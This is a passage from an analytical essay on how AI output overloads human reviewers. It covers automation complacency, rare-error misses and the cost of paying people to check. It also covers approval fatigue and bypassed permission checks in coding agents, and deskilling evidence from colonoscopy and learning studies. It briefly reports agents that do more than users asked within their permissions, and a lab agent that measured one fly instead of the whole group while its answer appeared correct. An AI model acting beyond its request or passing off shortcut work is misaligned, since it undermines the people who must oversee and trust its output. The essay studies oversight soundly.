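Japanese patent applications jumped more sharply, but the jump is weaker evidence. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) shows 82,188 applications in December 2025, 168.9% more than a year earlier. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But Herrera and Criado (2026), in *AI and the patent system*, point out that the surge has no convincing official explanation.

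The monthly figures give some reason to doubt that AI caused a general rise in Japanese patent applications. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) attributes the 17% rise in 2025 to a surge in December, and the office's own numbers support this. Applicants filed about 276,000 applications from January to November in each of 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 the office received 20,770, slightly fewer than a year before. If AI had made drafting cheaper for everyone, applications should have stayed high after December. The surge seems more likely to have come from a few very large filers, although they could well have used AI.

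The surge had not reached the examiners either. In Japan, an examiner takes up an application only after someone requests examination and pays a fee, and applicants have three years to do that. Requests rose by only 6.2% in December, and many of the extra applications may reach examiners later or not at all.

Whether AI can relieve an institution that it also floods depends on how long the flood keeps growing. Naito works this out using the load V × L, the number of outputs times the reviewer time each one needs. Suppose the load grows at a rate g each year while capacity stays fixed, and that capacity starts out s times as large as the load. The load then exceeds capacity after

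t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones that moment by ln(2)/ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years. Software that halves the time needed for each review buys the same 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load buys only 11.4.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that growth continues. An author who writes 50% more papers after adopting AI will not necessarily write another 50% more the next year. The preprint study is therefore better evidence for a one-time jump in volume than for compound growth. If capacity also compounds at least as fast as the load, the load never overtakes it. Hiring is unlikely to achieve that, so the outcome depends largely on whether AI can do some of the reviewing reliably.

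### From creating to reviewing

Inside organizations, the extra submissions come from colleagues. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, heard about this from managers and professionals on an industry panel. They write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that someone with no expertise in a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They say the person creating a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed.

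A reversal like this could happen even if no reviewer spends longer on a document. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour but review still takes two hours, review's share of the total time rises from 20% to 80%. The review workload grows if the writer uses the time saved to write more. In eight hours, the writer can now produce 16 reports, which need 32 hours of review instead of two. Tate and Yang report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

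Their account is based on conversations, so the percentages are impressions, but it shows how cost-cutting can add to overload. New Zealand's government has promoted AI partly to make up for a much smaller public service workforce. A manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and needed to work out how AI could make that possible. In both cases, the employer wants to save money, and the cuts then leave too few people to review the work.

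This shift is well advanced at the leading AI companies, where models write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, while employees set tasks, review results and remain responsible for what the company releases. Competition probably explains this delegation better than a backlog does, since nobody outside sends the companies this work, and a company that waited for its staff to read everything closely could fall behind rivals that did not. This is an inference from the companies' position, and cost and convenience surely matter too.

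Reviewers' time for each change depends on how the company uses the extra output. If the same engineers receive four times as much code, they have a quarter of the time to review each change, unless automated tests do some of the checking. Tests work well for code whose correct behaviour someone can specify in advance. They help less with research, where someone still has to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

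### Who controls the volume?

Naito's argument about growing load applies to institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. Naito argues that a hospital that uses AI to help its doctors with diagnosis is different, because the volume follows a caseload that the hospital controls. Hospitals do not fully control their caseload, since they do not choose how many people fall ill. But every scan needs a patient, and AI does not increase the number of patients. The hospital can also decide how many AI readings to order, and can order fewer if its doctors cannot check them.

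A journal has much less protection from overload. One author with a language model can send it many more papers, and little of the reviewing work falls on the author. If the journal uses AI to review papers faster, the quicker answers may attract more submissions. It can regain control of the volume only by restricting what it accepts, which is why some repositories have begun to limit submissions.

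Asylum claims and unemployment appeals fall somewhere between the hospital and the journal. The Home Office cannot choose how many people seek asylum, but each claim still needs a claimant who attends an interview. AI is therefore more likely to lengthen each file than to increase the number of claims. Longer files would still add to the load, because L rises even if V does not.

An AI company has more control over how much work it has to review than any of these institutions do, and could slow its models down whenever its reviewers fell behind. But it might not do so if its competitors kept going.

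## Do people catch fewer AI errors when they are busy and the AI is usually right?

A reviewer can start missing errors without losing any skill. A Nevada referee who knows the state's unemployment law well may still sign a bad AI draft because ten more are waiting, or because the last two hundred were fine. Psychologists measured similar lapses in flight simulators decades before people began reviewing AI drafts.

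### Watching a machine while doing two other jobs

The best-known experiment is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, in which they had to steer by hand, manage the fuel and watch the aircraft's systems. An automated monitor checked those systems for malfunctions, but it sometimes missed one, which the person then had to notice. The monitor was equally reliable throughout for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

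People caught 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the systems was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the monitor was.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less often than is warranted, usually because other tasks compete for attention. The automated monitor's consistency did harm only when people had other tasks to do. People seem to have relaxed because the monitor was consistent, whether or not it was good, since some of them had a monitor that was consistently poor.

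The monitor also failed much more often than a good modern system would. In a 1996 follow-up, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session, and people doing several tasks were again worse at noticing the failure than people who only watched. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

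A person doing three tasks at once has to neglect something, and it may be sensible to look at the gauges less often if steering matters more. They can therefore miss a failure even when they have divided their attention well. Telling them to be more vigilant would achieve little, because the problem is the workload.

The simulator tested whether people noticed what a machine had failed to report. An AI draft also proposes an answer, which may be wrong. Following bad advice is another form of automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in which incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from correct decisions they would otherwise have made. A referee faces both problems, since a draft can misstate one fact and omit another.

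### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewing a draft ruling is in some ways more like reading an X-ray than watching gauges, because the draft stays on the desk until someone signs it. Psychologists study tasks like reading X-rays as visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a knife in a suitcase. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they call this the low-prevalence effect.

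*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. When at most one image in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Targets are rarer in breast screening than in most experiments, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

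Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. One possible explanation is that people stop searching too early because they expect to find nothing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that, at least in searches where the display changes, people need stronger evidence before an item registers as a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to people thinking about something else.

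Some of the misses may be reasonable. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a target. If one suitcase in a thousand holds a knife, a vaguely knife-shaped shadow is probably something harmless, such as an umbrella, and a screener who stopped the belt for every such shadow would stop it constantly.

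The effect also depends on the procedure. In some experiments, people missed rare targets partly because they had got into a rhythm of answering "absent" and did so before they had finished looking. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, though in a later experiment people still often missed some kinds of rare target. An office that let people withdraw a signed ruling during the hour before it took effect might catch a few more errors with little extra effort.

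Extra time looks less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in short runs of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection rate, and it also produced more false alarms. The failure of slowing people down suggests that haste is not the whole problem. Reviewers in an overloaded office could still miss many errors even if they were given more time.

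All of these experiments used images, so it is unclear how large the effect is for text. A referee who doubts a legal citation can look it up, but a baggage screener can't look up a shadow on an X-ray. Still, most offices are interested in AI error rates of a few percent or less, and people searching images do worst in that range.

### What it costs to keep someone checking

People may choose to skip a check that isn't worth their while, whereas they don't choose to let their minds wander. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, studied what employers would have to pay to prevent skipped checks. They found that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

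The basic idea needs only one line of algebra. Suppose a check costs a worker c in time and tedium and finds an error with probability p, and the employer pays a bonus b for each error found. Checking is worth the worker's trouble only if p × b is at least c, so the bonus must satisfy

b ≥ c/p.

If a check costs the worker $1, the bonus has to be at least $20 when 5% of outputs contain an error, and $1,000 when 0.1% do.

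The employer would pay the $1,000 only about once in every 1,000 checks, so the average cost is $1 a check in both cases. But the employer would have to verify each reported error, find people willing to do hundreds of unpaid checks, and make sure nobody introduces errors to collect the payment.

The cost does rise sharply when the employer pays for correct work instead. A worker who submits the AI's output without checking it is right 99.9% of the time. Checking can raise that to 100% at best, so the employer has to pay $1,000 per correct output to make the extra 0.1 percentage points worth $1 to the worker. The employer owes that sum for nearly every output, including those the AI got right on its own.

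Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version that has Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their model the AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort costs c(e), with each extra unit costing more than the last. If the AI has made an error, the worker catches it with probability q(e), which rises more and more slowly with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The final output is correct with probability

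1 − p × (1 − q(e)).

The employer can't see the worker's effort and bases pay only on which outputs turn out to be correct. The worker knows the payment rule, the AI's error rate and how effort affects detection, and chooses the effort that best balances pay against trouble. If pay rises in proportion to correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, the employer must pay at least C/p per task to keep effort above any fixed minimum, where C depends on that minimum.

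Yin and colleagues also prove that more elaborate schemes, including spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. But the minimum cost they establish for the general case grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. For a worker indifferent to risk, it rises by a factor of about 2.3 when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, whereas the minimum for simple schemes rises by a factor of 50. The true cost may be well above this minimum, but the proof does not show that an elaborate scheme would cost as much as a simple one.

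How far this applies to a real office depends mostly on whether workers care only about money and effort, as the model assumes. A referee may also care about the claimant, and a radiologist may fear a lawsuit. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research for managers, maintains that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That worry is reasonable, but the model can't test it because it leaves out such norms. Employers can also observe some effort directly, such as whether a reviewer opened the evidence. They can also plant known errors and pay reviewers for finding them, as Yin and colleagues propose.

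Money seems to help people find rare targets, but only up to a point. In the visual search experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an unequal reward scheme improved people's detection of rare targets, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

People may also respond very differently to the same incentives. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models how much a rational worker verifies AI output and finds that small differences in skill can produce very different behaviour. An office's average detection rate could therefore hide a few people who check nearly everything and others who have stopped checking.

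Wharton's summary lists three unattractive options for employers: delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting its occasional failures without oversight, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also suggests a better option, AI with predictable weak spots. Suppose an AI is wrong in 0.1% of all cases, but its errors all fall within a recognisable 2%. Within that group the error rate is 5%, so a $20 bonus is enough and nobody has to check the other 98%.

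### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The idea that worse AI might keep people engaged predates today's language models. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which how thoroughly an organization should train its AI can depend partly on how the AI affects human effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters.

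Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and judged the candidates' mathematical ability. The résumés were based on an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, while others received recommendations from an AI whose quality Dell'Acqua varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and made less accurate decisions than those with the worse AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

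Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which recruiters read closely only when the AI's signal leaves them in doubt, which happens less often with a better AI. In the model, decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, get worse as it improves, and become perfect again when it is perfect. Decisions made with a useless AI are perfect only because the model assumes that a careful reader always gets the right answer.

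Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time. Those using an AI that was 75% accurate by itself were right 75.4% of the time, and those using one that was 85% accurate by itself were right 74.4% of the time. On this task, recruiters with the better AI would have done better by trusting it more. Using their own judgment, they assessed about 33 of the 44 résumés correctly, and they would have got about 37 right by accepting every recommendation.

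Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups would replicate. Recruiters learned how good their AI was from almost identical descriptions, one saying it had performed "well" and the other "very well". The main measure combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and the difference on this measure was barely statistically significant. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people look less closely when they believe the AI is good than that this makes their decisions worse.

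### Approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents now face this problem many times a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and that the prompts led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

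An approval rate of 97% proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, which is more suggestive because it shows that they are willing to say no. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so not every rejection is a caught error.

Anthropic also measured detection directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

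Anthropic published these results to promote an automated checker, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that the danger was detectable. Since August, it has replaced most permission prompts for new users. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

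The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Randomly timing the dangerous command would reduce this problem, but Anthropic does not report how it chose the moment. The experiment also tested only repetition, which is one part of overload. A fuller test would give some reviewers a deadline or a second task, as Parasuraman and colleagues did in 1993.

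Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the analysis includes only cases where harm was reported, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

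In 31 of the cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Reading the prompt carefully does not make the user safer, because the information they need is not in it. More time or better pay for checking would help only if it led the user to open the file.

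Approval prompts also miss mistakes in which an agent does more than the user asked but stays within the permissions the user granted. Some of the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described such cases. The study warns against treating repeated approval as evidence of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review that they can't inspect.

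Experienced users seem to deal with this by supervising differently. In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share grows with experience. Yet more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by the Greek Courier. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong.

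That would be a sensible way to use limited attention, and it is the best evidence here against the idea that people simply get careless. But users can interrupt an agent to give feedback as well as to stop a mistake. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval may also do more in each turn, which gives its user more to interrupt. Neither rate measures how many errors the user missed.

Watching an agent's work as a whole is also harder than it sounds. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab that was testing whether agents could do routine analysis. (Passi also co-wrote the position paper which argued that oversight degrades the overseer.) One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer fell within the allowed margin, so the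 researchers initially thought it had succeeded. They discovered only when they went back over its steps that it had measured one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to average.

Going back over an AI's steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read at normal speed. Few people would spend that long checking the answer to such a question, especially when the agents are usually right.

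The lab's lead researcher had found a quicker check for a different task. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two legs should show them moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, the analysis has gone wrong. This check takes a few seconds, but it requires knowing how flies walk, and it misses some errors, such as the agent shifting every label by one video frame.

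Passi and Singh write that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. This fits the older experiments, but Passi and Singh did not measure it in their fieldwork. The researchers in the lab were testing the agents and had good reason to look for mistakes, so they were probably more alert than someone using the same agent to finish a paper.

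### When fewer errors outweigh weaker checking

People can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through if the AI makes far fewer mistakes. Reviewers who now miss 20% of errors can at worst miss all of them, which would let through five times as many at the same error rate. If the number of outputs stays the same, an AI that cuts the error rate by more than a factor of five will therefore leave fewer undetected errors even if everyone stops checking. If reviewers now miss only 5%, the error rate has to fall by more than a factor of 20 for this to hold.

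The baggage experiment supports the same conclusion. Targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags fell by a factor of about 12. At least in that task, the low-prevalence effect was much too small to offset the drop in targets.

The argument works best where checking was already poor, because there is little checking left to lose. It also requires that growth in volume doesn't cancel out the gain in accuracy, and that the remaining errors aren't much more harmful. An agent that makes fewer typing mistakes but occasionally deletes a company's database may do more harm despite its lower error rate.

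People also have to judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. When the AI improves and the worker judges it accurately, the worker puts less effort into each project, completes more of them, and achieves more overall. If the worker overrates the AI, effort can fall so far that a better AI leads to worse results, at least over some range. If the worker underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly.

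Experience does not reliably correct such misjudgments. Qi and Wang cite an earlier model in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. They also cite a 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. Today's tools are much better, but the programmers misjudged their own work, which they were well placed to observe.

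An office that relies on its AI being accurate also needs to know if that changes, for instance after a software update or a new law. Even weak checking can help. Suppose an office produces 10,000 drafts a month, 0.1% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 5% of the errors. They will find about one error every two months. If the error rate jumps to 5%, they will find about 25 a month, and probably more, since people get better at spotting errors as errors become common, so somebody should notice the change. But if the error rate merely doubles to 0.2%, they will find about one error a month, and it could take them years to be sure that anything had changed.

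## Do people lose the skill to check AI when they stop doing the work?

A shorter queue may help reviewers who miss errors because they are rushed, but it won't help those who have forgotten how to do the work. The fear that AI causes this forgetting is based on the idea of cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. Saving a phone number instead of memorising it is offloading, and so is asking an AI to write a program.

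A programmer who has an AI write code gets less practice writing it. They also make fewer mistakes of their own, so they have fewer chances to learn to recognize and trace mistakes. And they know less about the program because they didn't make the choices behind it. An hour of careful reading can restore that knowledge, but it can't replace years of missed practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers using AI agents had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled with even simple problems.

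Deskilling can happen only to people who once had the skill. Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never develop the ability, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). A rusty expert once knew what good work looks like and can probably relearn the skill faster than a beginner could learn it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that checking work requires relevant knowledge, so novices may learn little from an AI's errors unless someone explains them.

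Hardly any studies have measured whether people catch fewer of AI's mistakes after working with it for a while, which is the question that matters for oversight. Most test how well people perform when the AI is taken away, and others ask people how much effort they put into thinking. Performance without the AI is a reasonable substitute when the job consists of spotting things, which is why so much of the debate is about colonoscopies.

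### Colonoscopies in Poland, Norway and Japan

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or severe.

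Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma within three months, while still doing hundreds of colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. That would be more a lapse of effort than a loss of skill, and doctors could presumably reverse it much faster.

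AI might also not be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been seeing different patients, though they were not necessarily busier, since the screening work had stopped. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

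With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved by themselves before it arrived, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Earlier trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points, so something may have been lowering detection whether or not the AI was on. That could be a loss of skill, but doctors who had grown careless in general would produce the same pattern.

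The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. People who start with unusually high scores tend to drift back toward the average with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with the clinics, where the best performers also fell furthest.

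*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication of the Polish study, and Yuichi Mori co-authored both. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

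| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough that a lasting drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. But AI had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

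Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect also fits a lapse of effort better than a loss of skill. This offers little reassurance to an institution that plans to keep using AI, because its reviewers will be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

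A Japanese study comes closer to that situation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half the examination rooms at one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good got better. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but noted that the study covered a single centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI.

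The detection rate is also a flawed measure because it counts tiny and dangerous growths alike. It could stay level while doctors got worse at finding dangerous growths, or fall without much harm. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in the Japanese data, doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

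There is therefore very little evidence that AI deskills doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Even so, in a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Older kinds of automation provide better evidence of lasting loss, because people have used them for longer. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In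 a study of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. Offices therefore may not be able to count on long-serving reviewers to keep the skills they learned before the software arrived. But the link between practice and performance may partly reflect better pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

### Learning with the answer one click away

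The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was also not significantly faster. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

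More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so never-skilling can also affect experienced people who use AI when they meet a new subject. The study was small, though, and participants were told to finish as fast as they could. They took the quiz right after at most 35 minutes of work, so it doesn't measure what people would know after months on the job. They also had to describe what they wanted to a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that need less explanation.

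In a larger trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students practise maths in the ordinary way, with a chatbot that would supply answers, or with an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in ordinary practice.

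The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than the control group, who had never had AI. The tutor did not cause this harm, but its students did not score significantly better than the control group, so its benefit was mostly limited to practice scores. The trial covered particular maths problems and an early generation of AI, and the exam did not test whether students could spot a chatbot's mistakes.

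Such effects can appear within minutes, so they may not be lost skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout.

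However, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and the AI helped weak participants get past that filter. When they instead excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions. More likely, people who had been copying answers had less warm-up and less patience, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

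### Who has tested whether people catch the AI's mistakes?

To settle the question, researchers would assign reviewers at random to months of work with or without AI, then give both groups the same AI output containing known errors and count how many each group found. Gan and Gan propose a similar long-term study. In their September 2026 review of the evidence, they found nothing that isolates the effect of lost practice on later error detection.

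The coding experiment is the closest test for newcomers. The gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on the debugging questions, which asked them to identify and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The theory of lost feedback would predict this pattern. But the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group the pattern may not hold up. The questions also came from a quiz, so nobody had to notice an error during ordinary work.

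*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also comes close to testing this loss of skill, but it measured how well people spot fake news rather than errors in an AI's advice. Participants judged news items with help from an AI and later without it. They got worse at recognising fakes by themselves, while their judgment of real news held steady. About 27% of them believed they had improved when they had got worse. A reviewer with that mistaken belief would see no reason to ask for help.

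In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers reported using the debugger less when they worked with AI, but their reports showed no detectable difference in how much they found and fixed bugs. This is mild evidence against the worry that developers lose the skill to check AI's work. However, the reports don't cover the bugs they missed, and if AI-written code contains more bugs, developers who find the same number are catching a smaller share.

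Surveys of office workers are weaker evidence still. Shen and Tamkin cite two from 2025. Gerlich found that frequent AI users showed worse critical thinking, and Lee and colleagues found that people reported less mental effort when they used AI. Neither survey can establish that AI was the cause, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Saving effort is also the purpose of the tool, and people who use it that way may still be able to check its output, just as someone using a calculator may still notice when a total is absurd.

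Work from 2026 added the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with little thought. *Verification Learning Theory* says people may keep copying an assistant despite its errors, citing Shaw and Nave (2026). Tsipursky describes a related experiment with 758 knowledge workers, in which those who used AI were 19% less likely to find the right solution to a business problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities.

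People did fail to notice AI errors in these cases, but they had the AI in front of them at the time. Much as in the experiments on divided attention, the failures show only that people didn't use their ability to find the error, not that they had lost it. The difference matters because better pay for checking might persuade someone who can find errors to look for them, but it wouldn't help someone who no longer knows what to look for.

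### Why some people keep what they learn

A study of 5,172 customer support agents, also described by Tsipursky, found the opposite of the school trial. The agents received AI-suggested replies during live chats and resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled staff. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. They seemed to have learned habits from it that stronger colleagues already had.

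The outages make this a more realistic test than most, although it covers only one company and the outages were not randomised. Tsipursky suggests that support agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and try again on the next case. A student who copies a solution skips the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach. The task probably matters too, because people can learn something about answering an angry customer from reading a good reply, but very little about solving an equation from reading its answer.

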